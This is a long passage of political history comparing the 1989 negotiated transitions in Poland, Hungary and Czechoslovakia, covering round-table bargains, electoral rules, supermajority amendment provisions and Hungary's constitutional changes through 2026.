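The negotiators fought over the majority the Sejm would need to override the Senate. The party had proposed three fifths, or 276 seats, exactly what the communists, peasants and democrats would hold between them. Solidarity insisted on two thirds and won. Kiszczak told the party leadership on 14 March that the dispute was over 2 percent of the votes. Stanisław Ciosek, who said he had devised the 65–35 split, told Hayden he had encouraged each side to think it could win the missing votes, because so many Poles belonged to both Solidarity and the party. Elster assumes the communists expected to easily win the eight seats they needed beyond the 65 percent.

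Nobody on the party's side gave the Senate that kind of attention. In September 1988 an internal party paper had proposed an advisory chamber, with a third of its members chosen by the president and the rest by approved organisations. In early March Aleksander Kwaśniewski, the young minister for youth affairs, suggested electing the Senate freely instead, to get Solidarity to accept the reserved seats and the presidency. Janusz Reykowski, a psychologist who led the party's team on political reform, was delighted and telephoned Wiatr, who told him it would be a disaster. By Reykowski's account, the party leadership planned to decide on the Tuesday, but the government's spokesman told foreign journalists about the proposal on the Sunday, and by then it was too late to withdraw it.

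The presidency got little more thought. Piotr Winczorek, the lawyer who had to present the plan, remembered colleagues writing down the president's powers on paper napkins while Solidarity's negotiators waited downstairs. The party had known since September that it would need a plan, so haste explains this improvisation less well than it would in Prague or East Berlin. Andrzej Werblan, a former member of the party's Politburo, gave Hayden a better explanation. The reformers worked in a tiny group, almost a conspiracy, because any wider discussion would have reached their opponents inside the party. More time would not have helped them much if they could not ask anyone's advice.

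### Sunday, 4 June

Solidarity won 160 of the 161 open seats in the first round and the last one two weeks later. It also won 99 of the 100 Senate seats, and a businessman friendly to the government won the other.

The guaranteed seats were not entirely safe either. Thirty-five of the regime's best-known figures, including the prime minister, stood unopposed on a national list, and each needed the support of half the voters. Poles voted by crossing out the names they didn't want, and 33 of the 35 lost. The law had no provision for such a defeat, and for two weeks the guaranteed majority fell from 299 seats to 266.

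Solidarity accepted a change in the election rules between the two rounds, though it could have insisted on the original ones. The change gave the empty seats to new candidates from the same parties. Werblan considered this unconstitutional, but Solidarity's leaders were more afraid of holding to the old rules. *Solidarity Comes to Power*, from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, explains that shutting the party out so completely might have provoked the hardliners to act, perhaps with help from neighbouring states.

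The party had been misreading its polls. In a January survey, about 26 percent of respondents said its activity served society well, and party officials took this as a rough measure of their vote. But nearly a third of the people approached in such surveys refused to answer, and many who did answer doubted that their replies were secret. By 10 April, days after the signing, only 15 percent of those willing to state a preference said they would vote for the government side. Rakowski recalled assuming that all the undecided voters would side with the party. One of Jaruzelski's closest associates warned colleagues not to win by too much, in case they marginalised Solidarity. The result surprised Solidarity's leaders as much as the party's.

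### The voting rule that might have saved the party

The result was much more lopsided in seats than in votes. By Hayden's figures, about 70 percent of voters supported Solidarity and 25 percent the party. But most provinces elected two senators, each of whom needed an absolute majority, so a side with 70 percent support would usually take both seats. The party also split its vote by running nearly two candidates for every Senate seat, while Solidarity ran exactly one.

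Kaminski (1999) argues in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* that a different voting rule, the single transferable vote, would have been acceptable to both sides and far better for the communists. Voters rank the candidates in a district with several seats, and a candidate wins by reaching a quota. With four seats, the quota is just over a fifth of the votes. Votes above the quota pass to the voters' next choices, as do votes for eliminated candidates. A party with a quarter of the vote can therefore expect about one seat in four instead of none.

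Taagepera and Kaminski (2025), in *The Tailor of Marrakech*, put the old regime's share of the Sejm under this rule at about 72 to 75 percent. The party had ruled out voting by party list because it did not want to register rival parties and hoped to run television personalities under their own names. The transferable vote required neither lists nor party registration, and Estonia used it in 1990, while still part of the Soviet Union. Taagepera and Kaminski blame the party's failure to think of it on a lack of expert advice. One of the party's specialists asked a leading Polish voting theorist for help and received an obscene reply.

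The leadership ignored the advice it did receive. Werblan wrote to the prime minister on 17 March recommending proportional voting for the Senate, which he estimated would give the party about 30 seats. Stanisław Gebethner, a constitutional lawyer on the government side, proposed something similar with 13 large districts. A party secretary told Gebethner that this was academically interesting, but that the provincial secretaries were confident of winning under majority voting. The provincial secretaries were unlikely to report that their own provinces were lost.

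Kaminski is convincing about the Senate and the humiliation, but less so about the survival of communist rule. A share of 72 to 75 percent means 331 to 345 seats, well above the 307 needed to override the Senate, and leaves Solidarity with 115 to 129. With the 103 peasants and democrats, Solidarity would have had 218 to 232 votes, and a majority was 231. The same two parties could therefore have brought the communists down, or come close, by deserting them. They would have had less reason to desert after a respectable result, so Kaminski may still be right, but the outcome would have depended on their willingness to do it as well as on the voting rule.

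### The agreement comes apart

Jaruzelski became president on 19 July with 270 votes, one more than he needed. Thirty-one of the 299 members in reserved seats did not vote for him, most of them from the two allied parties. Seven Solidarity members spoiled their ballots, which lowered the number of votes required, and he would have lost if they had voted against him instead.

Jaruzelski nominated Kiszczak as prime minister, but Kiszczak couldn't form a government. In August, four months after the round table agreement had guaranteed the communists and their allies a majority, the United Peasants' Party and the Democratic Party changed sides, giving Solidarity and its new partners 264 of the 460 seats. Mazowiecki became prime minister with a cabinet that still included several communists, among them Kiszczak, who remained interior minister.

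The institutions lasted longer. Parliament amended the inherited constitution in December 1989 to fit the new political and economic order but left some obsolete clauses in place, perhaps by oversight, as Elster suggests. Each house set up a committee to write a new constitution. The Senate had the better claim because it was the only freely elected house. Geremek, who chaired the Sejm's committee, replied that a parliament that had passed a hundred laws to change the system could also pass a constitution. Expert advisers did most of the drafting, and Elster found that fears of communist bias were unfounded.

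The Senate, which Kwaśniewski had conceded to secure the bargain, outlasted it. Elster doubts there were good impartial reasons for keeping a second chamber. But the Senate was popular, and a new constitution needed its approval, so the Sejm's drafters could not propose to abolish it.

In autumn 1990 parliament decided that a new constitution would need the support of two thirds of both houses sitting together, and then a referendum. Neither the Solidarity camp, with 260 members after the election, nor the old bloc was close to the required 374 of 560 votes. The rule protected the country from a one-sided constitution but delayed a new one. Taagepera and Kaminski think that Poland missed its best moment, just after the election, when few organised interests had formed. Solidarity's leaders used it for economic reform and paid little attention to political institutions. The politicians then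 learned quickly. At a 1990 workshop on electoral systems, after a single three-hour lecture, Kaminski overheard party leaders discussing how to rig the next law in their own favour.

Parliament did not pass the election law until 28 June 1991. The ACE Project notes that participants in the debate often changed their positions, and Taagepera and Kaminski add that the main parties switched sides according to their poll ratings. The free election that October produced an extremely fragmented Sejm. Political scientists measure fragmentation by the effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the parties' shares. Four equal parties give 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4, while one large party and several tiny ones give a figure only a little above 1. Poland's figure was 10.7. One party gained an estimated seven seats by setting up at least four decoy parties and linking their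 lists to its own.

This parliament could not agree on a full constitution, but in 1992 it adopted an interim one, known as the Small Constitution, covering relations between the president, the government and parliament. According to Winczorek, the Small Constitution settled which of the president's decisions needed the prime minister's signature, a question the negotiators had left open. By then the president was Wałęsa, who had won a popular election in late 1990. Jaruzelski, for whom the communists had wanted a strong presidency, had held the office for less than eighteen months.

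A new electoral law in 1993 caused the opposite problem. The right-wing parties that had come out of Solidarity stayed divided and won about 32 percent of the vote but only 8 percent of the seats. The communists' reformed successor party won the election. The parliament elected that year, with most of the right outside it, passed the constitution of 1997. Public Seminar's *The People's Vote That Ended Communism* describes the narrow majority that ratified it as a loose coalition of post-communist and post-Solidarity voters, fiercely opposed by other Solidarity veterans. Poland also had no lustration law until 1997.

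### Too early, or early enough to learn?

Some Poles think that Solidarity settled too soon. The sociologist Michael Kennedy (2002) reports their argument that with better leadership or more patience, the system would have crumbled further and made a compromise unnecessary. Later events in Prague seem to support them. But Kennedy objects that these critics tend to overlook the risk of violence, and participants in early 1989 did not know how the neighbouring regimes would react. The regimes elsewhere also crumbled partly because Poland had gone first, so if Solidarity had waited, a better moment might have taken much longer to arrive.

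Kennedy thinks the talks helped change Polish political culture from mobilising against enemies to valuing compromise and dialogue. He draws on a 1999 conference of many of the participants, who had reasons to think well of what they had done. Their behaviour in the summer of 1989 fits his view. Solidarity helped repair the national list, some of its members let Jaruzelski win, and the party handed over the government without a fight. But fear would explain most of this equally well. Grażyna Staniszewska, who negotiated for Solidarity on the economy, told Hayden that when the party agreed so quickly to legalise the union, she was sure it was a trap.

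Solidarity's organisation was an advantage. Within two months it found a single candidate for each of 261 seats and campaigned for all of them across the country. It owed this ability more to long preparation, through the movement of 1980 and the underground years that followed, than to slow bargaining. But the movement had split into rival parties by the first free election.

The bargain was easy to correct mainly because the party had protected itself so badly. Its guarantees depended on two allied parties that had never before had a reason to be disloyal, and on votes it wrongly expected to win. Kwaśniewski later said that if anyone had predicted a result of 99 to 1, there would have been no free elections to the Senate. Ciosek claimed instead that knowing the result would have changed little. Kwaśniewski is more believable, since the party had fought for weeks over 2 percent of the Sejm.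 With better information, the party would have asked for stronger guarantees, and Solidarity, which also underestimated its own support, might well have granted them.

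## Hungary: interim rules that lasted twenty years

Hungary's opposition had watched the Polish bargain and wanted a better one. In talks that ran from 13 June to 18 September 1989, it secured free elections with no reserved seats. To prepare for them, the negotiators and then parliament rewrote nearly the whole communist constitution, and stated in the preamble that the new text was temporary. It stayed in force until the end of 2011. By then Fidesz, one of the parties at the talks, had won about 53 percent of the vote and used the text's own amendment rule to replace it. In April 2026 another party, Tisza, won the same power over the constitution with about the same share of the vote.

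### Nine groups with a veto each

In early 1989 the ruling party hoped to negotiate with each opposition group separately. The groups had grown out of small circles of intellectuals, and none had anything like Solidarity's following. On 15 March a huge demonstration in Budapest showed the groups that they had public support, and speakers there told them to unite. A week later, at the suggestion of an association of independent lawyers, they formed the Opposition Round Table. The term "round table", which in Poland had referred to talks between the regime and the opposition, was first used in Hungary for the opposition's own meetings.

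The Opposition Round Table eventually had nine members. The most important were the Hungarian Democratic Forum, the Alliance of Free Democrats and Fidesz, then a party for people under 35. Members had to aim for popular sovereignty, refuse any share in the ruling party's privileges and make no alliance with it. Every member could veto any decision. Bozóki, in *The Significance of the Roundtable Talks*, considers the veto a great source of unity, because using it would leave the whole opposition without a position, and a member had to be sure its objection was worth that. Members often abstained, or voted no while stating that they were not using their veto.

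The ruling party wanted two-sided talks between itself and the opposition, and it also wanted places for organisations close to it, such as the official women's association. The compromise was to make these organisations a separate "Third Side" in the talks.

The talks opened nine days after the Polish election. Three days later, 250,000 people attended the reburial of Imre Nagy, the prime minister of the 1956 revolution, whom the regime had executed. Sixteen organisations sent the 573 participants, who worked on three levels. Plenary sessions, with three delegates from each organisation, approved agreements and declarations. Middle-level sessions, with two delegates from each, settled principles. Twelve working committees, six political and six economic, did the detailed work, with five delegates from each of the three sides. Lawyers were the majority in every political committee except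 the one on the media. Bozóki reports that the economic committees finished without making any decisions.

The two main sides first disagreed about the agenda. The opposition thought it had no right to write a constitution, because nobody had elected it and critics were already accusing it of making a deal without consulting the public. It wanted to negotiate only the laws needed for a free election, such as those on voting and party finance, and leave everything else to the new parliament. The ruling party insisted on discussing the constitution, the presidency and a constitutional court. It had accepted that the election law would give it no formal advantage, so it wanted its own people in the new institutions early. It made agreement on these subjects a condition for a peaceful transition. The opposition gave in, and so negotiated Hungary's constitution with a party that was losing power.

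The Hungarians knew more than the Poles had known in February, because they had seen the Polish election result. By-elections at home in late July also confirmed that the opposition was gaining. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev both advised keeping the process under control and cared more about its direction than its speed. Bozóki thinks the Hungarian negotiators were more impatient than reformers in either the East or the West.

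### Four questions for the voters

The agreement of 18 September covered six draft laws: the revised constitution, a constitutional court, political parties, parliamentary elections, and two reforms of criminal law. It left four disputes open. The ruling party would not account for its property, disband its Workers' Militia, or stop organising in workplaces. The fourth dispute, over when and how to elect a president, had also split the opposition. Nobody settled what would happen to the secret-police files.

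Fidesz and the Free Democrats refused to sign. Under the unity rule, either could have stopped the others from signing. They gave up this veto in exchange for a chance to announce, on camera at the signing ceremony, that they would demand a referendum on the four open questions. They collected more than 200,000 signatures in three weeks. Bozóki points out that the split trapped the ruling party, though nobody had planned it. The parties that signed held the ruling party to the agreed laws, while those that refused took the remaining disputes to the voters.

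The presidency mattered most. According to Elster, everybody expected Imre Pozsgay, the ruling party's best-known reformer, to win an early popular election. In October the party dissolved itself to found a new socialist party, which only a small fraction of its members joined. Elster calls the move a disastrous miscalculation and compares its effect on morale to that of the Polish election.

Hungarians voted on 26 November. Parliament had already acted on the militia and the workplaces, and about 95 percent approved each of the three less divisive proposals. The proposal to elect the president only after the new parliament passed by 50.07 percent to 49.93, a margin of about 6,000 votes out of more than four million. If it had failed, Hungarians would probably have elected a president from the old ruling party before they had a freely elected parliament.

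### A constitution assembled from what was to hand

The old parliament passed the revised constitution on 18 October 1989, and Hungary became a republic again five days later. Amendments continued through 1990, until they had replaced about 95 percent of the clauses. Elster wrote in 1991 that the revisions took place "in a hurry, with little systematic intention", and that they seemed to lack any spirit of constitutionalism.

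This verdict is surprising, since the talks lasted fourteen weeks and the Polish round table only two months. But the length of the talks is a poor guide to the time spent on the constitution, which only one of the twelve working committees handled. The opposition was mainly trying to stop the ruling party from cheating before the election. Elster's figure also includes the period after the talks, when first the old parliament and then the new one kept changing what the negotiators had agreed.

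The rules for choosing a president show how this affected the text. The October version had parliament choose the president, but allowed a popular vote for the first president if the election came early. In March 1990 the old parliament switched to popular election, and that summer the new parliament switched back to election by parliament. The Socialists then forced another referendum, but only about 14 percent of voters took part, far too few for a valid result. So parliament kept the power to choose the president "virtually by default", as Elster puts it.

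The drafters borrowed heavily from West Germany, taking its model of a powerful constitutional court and, in 1990, its constructive vote of no confidence, under which parliament can dismiss a prime minister only by choosing a successor in the same vote. For the presidency, the opposition turned to a 1946 law from Hungary's brief period of partial democracy after the war. Historians at the talks, including József Antall of the Democratic Forum, liked such Hungarian precedents because they gave the change respectable historical roots.

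Other parts came from the communist text. In 2007 the constitution still described parliament as the supreme organ of state power and required it to determine the country's social and economic plan, although Hungary had long been a market economy. These provisions did no harm, but the inherited amendment rule was more important. The communist constitution had allowed a single chamber to amend it by a vote of two thirds of its members. The rule constrained nobody while one party controlled every seat, and the drafters kept it although it had never been tested among competing parties. If haste makes people use whatever rules are available, this is the clearest Hungarian example.

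Bozóki takes a kinder view of the patchwork. The negotiators had 1956 in mind and kept to legal forms to avoid violence. Communist law required a "social debate" before legislation, and the talks could pass for one. He compares the process to rebuilding a boat on the open sea, an image he takes from Elster. When people on the right later complained that too many of the old elite had kept their positions, Antall, by then prime minister, replied that they should have made a revolution.

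Under its new preamble, Hungary's constitution was an interim text that would serve until the country adopted a new one. However, it had no expiry date, and the only procedure for replacing it was the ordinary amendment rule.

### Too many vetoes, and a pact to remove some

The constitutional court opened on 1 January 1990. Anyone could ask it to strike down a law, without showing that the law had affected them personally. The court abolished the death penalty before the end of its first year. Over the next decade, its judges gave the constitution much of the coherence it had lacked by working out general principles from a text that contained few.

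The other main safeguard was the supermajority rule. Hungary required a two-thirds majority both to amend the constitution and to pass ordinary laws on many subjects, including elections. In Bozóki's account, the negotiators tended to over-insure because they wore a "cloak of ignorance" about who would win. A party that may soon be in opposition wants the winner to need its consent, and when every party reasons this way, the list of protected subjects grows quickly.

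The founding election in March and April 1990 showed that they had required two-thirds majorities for far too many laws. The Democratic Forum won 164 of the 386 seats and formed a coalition with two smaller parties, which together gave the government 229 seats. That was a comfortable majority for choosing a prime minister, but 29 short of the 258 votes needed to pass a two-thirds law. The opposition could therefore have blocked much of the government's programme.

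Antall approached the Free Democrats, the largest opposition party, and the two leaderships signed a pact on 29 April. It shortened the list of two-thirds laws and introduced the constructive vote of no confidence. In return, the Free Democrat writer Árpád Göncz became president. The pact was poor in terms of participation, because two groups of leaders negotiated it in private and then presented it to everyone else. But it made the country governable and corrected a serious design error within weeks of the election that exposed it.

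The pact did not change the rule for amending the constitution. In 1990 nobody had much reason to worry about that rule, since the largest party held only 42 percent of the seats.

### The coalition that tied its own hands

In 1991 Elster expected new constitutional efforts in Hungary within a few years, and he was right. The Socialists won the 1994 election and formed a coalition with the Free Democrats. Together the two parties had 53 percent of the list votes and 278 seats, 20 more than they needed to write a constitution on their own.

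They chose not to, and in 1995 parliament added a clause requiring four fifths of its members to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. Each of the six parliamentary parties had the same number of members on the drafting committee, regardless of the party's size, and a proposal needed the support of five of the six parties. The process was much more inclusive than the round table, and its participants had won elections.

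The attempt to write a new constitution failed because of opposition within the governing coalition. In June 1996 an outline fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed when some Socialists withheld their votes because they wanted stronger social rights and a formal role for negotiations between unions and employers. The committee tried again, but interest faded as the 1998 election approached.

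The parties could let the attempt at a new constitution fail because the interim one was working. The court had filled the worst gaps, and no government was in a crisis that only a new text could resolve. Each party wanted something in a new constitution, but none wanted it enough to give up something else. Elster described this loss of will in countries that try to write constitutions in quiet times.

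The attempt left behind the four-fifths clause, which had a flaw. The clause was an ordinary part of the constitution and did not require a four-fifths vote for its own repeal, so a two-thirds vote was enough.

### How half the votes become two thirds of the seats

The danger came from combining the amendment rule with the election law. According to Elster, Communist parties across most of the region wanted single-member districts because their candidates were better known, while opposition parties wanted proportional voting from party lists. Hungary's negotiators agreed to use both systems. Voters elected 176 members from single-member districts and most of the rest from regional lists. A national list, with at least 58 seats, compensated parties for votes that had not helped to elect anyone.

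District elections favor the leading party, as Poland's Senate election had shown, and a party that leads by a similar margin across the whole country can win nearly every district. Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally did so in April 2010, when they won about 53 percent of the list votes and their opponents were divided among a discredited Socialist party, the far right and a new green party.

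| Type of seat, 2010 | Seats available | Won by Fidesz and its ally | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-member districts | 176 | 173 | 98% |
| Regional lists | 146 | 87 | 60% |
| National compensation list | 64 | 3 | 5% |
| Total | 386 | 263 | 68% |

The compensation list gave almost all its seats to the losing parties, as intended, but it was too small to make the overall result proportional. A strictly proportional system would have given Fidesz about 204 seats for the same votes. The actual system gave it 59 more, which put it five seats above the two-thirds threshold.

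The same calculation works for any mixture of districts and lists. If districts make up a share *a* of all seats, and a party wins a share *w* of the districts and a share *v* of the list seats, its share of parliament is *aw* + (1 − *a*)*v*. Under the election law in use since 2014, districts fill 106 of the 199 seats, so *a* is about 0.53. The other 93 are list seats, and a party with 53 percent of them would have 49. A two-thirds majority takes 133 seats, so the party would also need 84 districts, about four in every five.

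| Election | Winner | List votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Socialists and Free Democrats | 53% | 278 of 386 | 72% |
| 2010 | Fidesz and ally | 53% | 263 of 386 | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz and ally | 45% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz and ally | 49% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz and ally | 54% | 135 of 199 | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 of 199 | 71% |

Governing coalitions won less than two thirds of the seats in parliament in the elections of 1990, 1998, 2002 and 2006. In every other election since 1989, the winners reached two thirds, twice with less than half of the vote.

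Hungary had no second check on constitutional change to offset an election law that produced such majorities. It has no upper house, and the constitution required neither a referendum, as Poland's 1990 rule did, nor a confirming vote by the next parliament.

### Replacing the constitution by its own rules

Viktor Orbán, the leader of Fidesz, had been a young negotiator in 1989. As prime minister ten years later, he told a conference in Vienna that 1989 was the last year of dictatorship and that the less remained of it, the better. Bozóki answered in 2000 that people who wanted to restart the revolution could not win elections. Fidesz did lose in 2002 and 2006, but in 2010 it won enough seats to write a new constitution, though its campaign had said little about one.

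The new parliament repealed the four-fifths clause by a two-thirds vote in July 2010. In the same month it changed how it chose constitutional judges. Until then each party had one seat on the nominating committee, so the government needed some opposition support for its candidates. The new committee gave parties seats according to their strength in parliament. In the autumn the court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay, and parliament responded by removing most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget.

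The bill for a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, reached parliament in mid-March 2011 and passed on 18 April by 262 votes to 44. The Socialists and the greens boycotted the vote, and there was no referendum. In *Kiegészítő ajánlás a Magyarország Alaptörvénye címmel benyújtott T/2627. számú törvényjavaslat vitájához* (2011), parliament's constitutional committee (Országgyűlés Alkotmányügyi bizottsága) derived the two-thirds requirement from Articles 19 and 24 of the existing constitution, which the bill would abolish. Fidesz followed the procedure of 1989 to replace that year's settlement, much as the opposition had followed communist procedure to dismantle the old system.

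The Fundamental Law kept the two-thirds laws, renamed them cardinal laws, and extended them to matters that governments normally decide by simple majority, such as parts of pension and family tax policy. In 1989 these laws were meant to make the winner of an election consult the losers. Now Fidesz could pass them alone, and a later government with an ordinary majority could not change them.

Fidesz also rewrote the election law. It cut parliament to 199 members and abolished the second round of voting in the districts, which had given divided opponents a chance to unite behind one candidate. It raised the districts' share of seats from 46 to 53 percent. Parties also received extra list votes for the districts they won, in proportion to their margin of victory. Together, these changes enlarged the leading party's bonus, and Fidesz reasonably expected to be the leading party.

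### The same power in other hands

Tisza came first in the April 2026 election under Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who had broken with the party two years earlier. Under Orbán's election law, it won 141 seats, eight more than it needed to rewrite the constitution and a larger majority than he had ever won under that law.

Magyar's government started amending the Fundamental Law at once. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Bayer (2026) reported in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* that the limit applies to Magyar and also counts Orbán's past terms, which rules out Orbán's return as prime minister. On 22 June the government published a much larger package, the seventeenth amendment, and gave the public five days to comment. It ended the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. It also set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional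 judges, which removed the court's 70-year-old president, Péter Polt.

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compared the retirement age to the one Fidesz imposed in 2011, when it lowered the age for all judges to 62 to force out senior ones. The EU's highest court later found this unlawful. Human Rights Watch accepted that the government had a mandate to undo the packing of state institutions, but objected to the haste and the lack of due process. It noted that the constitution already provided a way to impeach the president.

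Impeachment was a problem because the constitutional court would have conducted it, and the government also wanted to remove that court's president. A government that inherits captured institutions can either ask them to judge themselves or override them, and overriding them looks much like the original capture. But this dilemma excuses only the changes needed to repair the institutions. Magyar Helsinki Bizottság (2026), a Hungarian human rights group, welcomed an interim reform ahead of a slower process for a full constitution, but objected that much of the package was not urgent. It saw no convincing reason to rush through changes such as a limit on how long members of parliament may serve.

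Népszava's *Sürgősséggel tárgyalhatnak az Alaptörvény tizenhetedik módosításáról* (2026) describes the government's request for an urgent debate on 7 July. The amendment took effect on 19 July. One provision reduces the number of cardinal laws, much as the 1990 pact cut the number of two-thirds laws. This is a real concession because it lets future governments without Tisza's majority change more laws.

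The changes to the constitutional court are mixed. Népszava's *Maga választhatná meg elnökét az Alkotmánybíróság, nem pedig az Országgyűlés* (2026) reported on 27 July that a draft law would let the judges, rather than parliament, choose the court's president for a three-year term. On the same day parliament elected a new judge, although Amnesty International had criticised Tisza for using its two-thirds majority to do so this early. The government also planned to keep the much-criticised system for nominating judges, according to Sereg (2026) in *A Tisza-kormány változatlanul hagyná a sokat bírált alkotmánybíró-jelölési rendszert*. A party with a two-thirds majority has little to gain from changing that system while it is in power, and probably could not change it afterwards.

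### The process that opened in December 2026

On 4 December Magyar announced that work on a new constitution had started. Holló (2026), in *Van egy Alaptörvényünk, amit ketten írtak tableten, Józsi meg Geri*, reported his remark that the country already had one that two men had written on a tablet and did not need another like it. The government published a draft law on how to prepare the constitution, and the public has until 15 January 2027 to comment. Николаев (2026), in *В Венгрии начали работу над новой конституцией*, reported for Russian state television that Magyar hoped parliament would approve the framework in February. Magyar expected the whole process to take about a year and end in a referendum.

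The draft creates a Constitution-Making Body of 40 members. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, lists who would nominate them:

| Nominated by | Members |
|---|---|
| Governing party's group in parliament | 10 |
| Opposition groups in parliament | 6 |
| Parties outside parliament | 4 |
| Civil organisations concerned with the rule of law | 7 |
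| Bar association, National Judicial Council and prosecutor general | 3 |
| Law faculties, a legal research institute and the Academy of Sciences | 10 |

Tisza would nominate a quarter of the members, though it holds 71 percent of the seats in parliament. The political scientist Gábor Török sees this as self-restraint, but he also notes that the body will have no decision-making power and that the government will write the final text (Gábor 2026, *Így készül az új alkotmány*). In 1989 each opposition group could block an agreement despite having no electoral mandate, whereas the members of the new body will only be able to give advice. Even the 1995 committee had more power, because the governing parties had agreed not to proceed without the agreement of most of the other parties.

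In August two civil groups asking for a broader process sent the government an open letter, signed by more than 50 experts, proposing a working group to set minimum standards for consultation. They had received no reply by October, according to *„Nem szexi téma az alkotmányozás, de azzá lehet tenni* (Illik, 2026). Lóránt Horváth, who chairs one of the groups, wanted a constitution that the losers of the next election would also regard as their own. A September opinion article in 444, *Itt van kilenc lépés* (2026), proposed national forums, an assembly of randomly chosen citizens and several rounds of consultation before the referendum. It warned that the government might otherwise produce another empty consultation.

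On 5 December Magyar invited every Hungarian to take part in making the constitution, and said it was unprecedented in the country's history for everyone to have a say on its most important law. ma.hu's *Alkotmányozás* (2026) reported the appeal the next morning. His claim is too strong, because Fidesz mailed voters a questionnaire about the constitution in early 2011, and more than 900,000 people answered, with little visible effect on the text. A binding referendum on the resulting text would be new, and much harder to ignore than a questionnaire.

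The referendum may also be hard to win. *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026), an article in Magyar Nemzet, a daily newspaper close to Fidesz, argued that it could easily be invalid under present rules. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but the Fundamental Law, as Fidesz wrote it, does require valid votes from more than half of all eligible voters. In 2016 opponents of Orbán's referendum on migrant quotas made it invalid by staying at home or spoiling their ballots, although nearly everyone who cast a valid vote supported him. Fidesz's voters could do the same to Magyar's referendum. Tisza could lower the threshold with its two-thirds majority, but changing the rules shortly before the vote would weaken the consent that the referendum is meant to show.

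Magyar also said that the election law and the law on party finance must change, and that the next election will take place under the new rules. This matters more for preventing one-party capture than most of what the constitution may contain, because a more proportional election law would make it unlikely that any party could again rewrite the constitution alone. Tisza would also be giving up an advantage that has just brought it to power.

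### Did the design of 1989 invite capture?

The case against the negotiators is that their choices, though individually defensible, were dangerous in combination. They kept the one-party state's rule for amending the constitution and paired it with an election law that gives the winner a larger share of seats than of votes. They also called the text temporary, which gave any later majority a respectable reason to replace it.

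Defenders of the interim rules can point out that Hungarians voted out their government in 1994, 1998, 2002 and 2010, and each time the losers left office. Governments of both left and right also obeyed the constitutional court when it ruled against them. The best evidence for the defence is from 1994, when a coalition with more seats than Fidesz would have in 2010 limited its own power under the same rules. The rules allowed capture for two decades, but it happened only when a party sought it.

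Defenders also argue that no text can stop a determined supermajority. Poland gives them some support, because from 2015 a government without the votes to change the constitution took control of the constitutional court by using ordinary laws and ignoring rulings it disliked. But the argument is overstated for Hungary, where the margins were tiny. Fidesz had 263 votes in 2010, and a three-quarters rule would have required 290. In 2014 and 2018 it had exactly the 133 seats it needed for a two-thirds majority. A compulsory referendum, or a second vote after the next election, would have made Fidesz defend its text before the public. Stricter rules would not have made Orbán more moderate, but they would have forced him to find allies or break the law openly, and both are harder than winning a vote in a parliament he already controlled.

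Strict amendment rules also make a bad constitution harder to repair. If Fidesz had entrenched its Fundamental Law behind a three-quarters rule, Tisza's 141 seats would have been nine too few to change it. The weak rules that let Fidesz take over the constitution in 2010 also let Tisza start repairing the damage within three months of the election.

Haste explains some of this. The drafters of 1989 had a few months, many other things to negotiate and no mandate, and they left the inherited amendment rule alone. The election law is harder to blame on haste, since all sides bargained over it at length and knew it would favour large parties. Hungary then had twenty years to correct the combination of the two rules. In 1995 a coalition with 278 votes and no deadline wrote the four-fifths clause to prevent what happened later. It could have protected the clause by requiring a four-fifths vote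 to repeal it.

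## Czechoslovakia: new politics under the old constitution

Czechoslovakia's opposition also kept the communist constitution in 1989, but that constitution proved too hard to change, not too easy. A single election was enough to win control of Hungary's constitution, whereas 31 of the 350 members of Czechoslovakia's parliament could block any change to theirs. The parliament elected in 1990 to write a new constitution never did so, and at the end of 1992 the country split in two. Haste explains only part of this failure, even though Czechoslovakia looks like the clearest case of damage done by haste. The opposition had little time to write new rules in December 1989, but politicians then had more than two years to replace the old ones.

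### Six weeks from the march to the presidency

Two days after riot police beat the students in Prague, the Czech opposition founded Civic Forum. Slovaks formed their own movement, Public Against Violence, in Bratislava. Civic Forum did not expect to govern. Verfassungsblog's *Round Tables in Czechoslovakia and the Future of Post-Sovereign Politics* (2019) says Civic Forum first planned to hold a dialogue with those in power and watch from outside while the Communist Party reformed itself. But the crowds kept growing because each rally made the next one safer to join. The party's top leaders resigned on 24 November, a general strike followed on the 27th, and on the 29th parliament removed the party's leading role from the constitution.

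Civic Forum did not decide to take over key ministries and run Havel for president until the night of 5 December. Five days later President Gustáv Husák swore in a government led by Marián Čalfa, in which communists were a minority, and then resigned. Ján Čarnogurský, one of the new deputy prime ministers, had left jail three weeks earlier. The Los Angeles Times reported that he would help supervise the ministry that controlled the state police.

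The president was chosen by a parliament elected in 1986 from a single list of candidates. *Revolution by the Law* (Roubal 2015) uses Civic Forum's records to show that its leaders were unsure of these deputies. Petr Pithart, who soon became Czech prime minister, said the Communist Party could give its deputies only two more orders, to go to hell and to elect Havel. He doubted that anyone could enforce the second in a secret ballot. Another activist expected no resistance, and said of the typical deputy: "Such person has neighbours, lives in a neighbourhood, and has relatives".

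On 11 December the communists surprised Civic Forum by proposing that voters elect the president directly. Civic Forum opposed the proposal, even though it was demanding free elections. Its constitutional lawyer, Zdeněk Jičínský, argued that the Czechs, who outnumbered the Slovaks two to one, could then choose a president on their own. This was a fair objection, but Civic Forum also had a tactical reason, since it dominated the city squares and had nothing to gain from competing for votes so early. It called crowds to the parliament building, and on 29 December the deputies elected Havel, who had been in prison until May.

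### Replacing the deputies

An empty parliament would have been worse for the opposition than one full of communists, because constitutional changes needed the votes of a fixed share of all members. An empty seat therefore had the same effect as a vote against. Jičínský saw this danger before his colleagues did. On 28 November he proposed that parliament dismiss its compromised members and elect their replacements itself, a procedure called co-optation. He had lost two seats himself when the party used it to remove reformers after the invasion of 1968.

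On 28 December parliament filled more than twenty seats that members had given up. One went to Alexander Dubček, the Slovak who had led the reforms of 1968, and the deputies immediately elected him chairman. Civic Forum had a private list of 84 members it wanted to remove, but few of them resigned.

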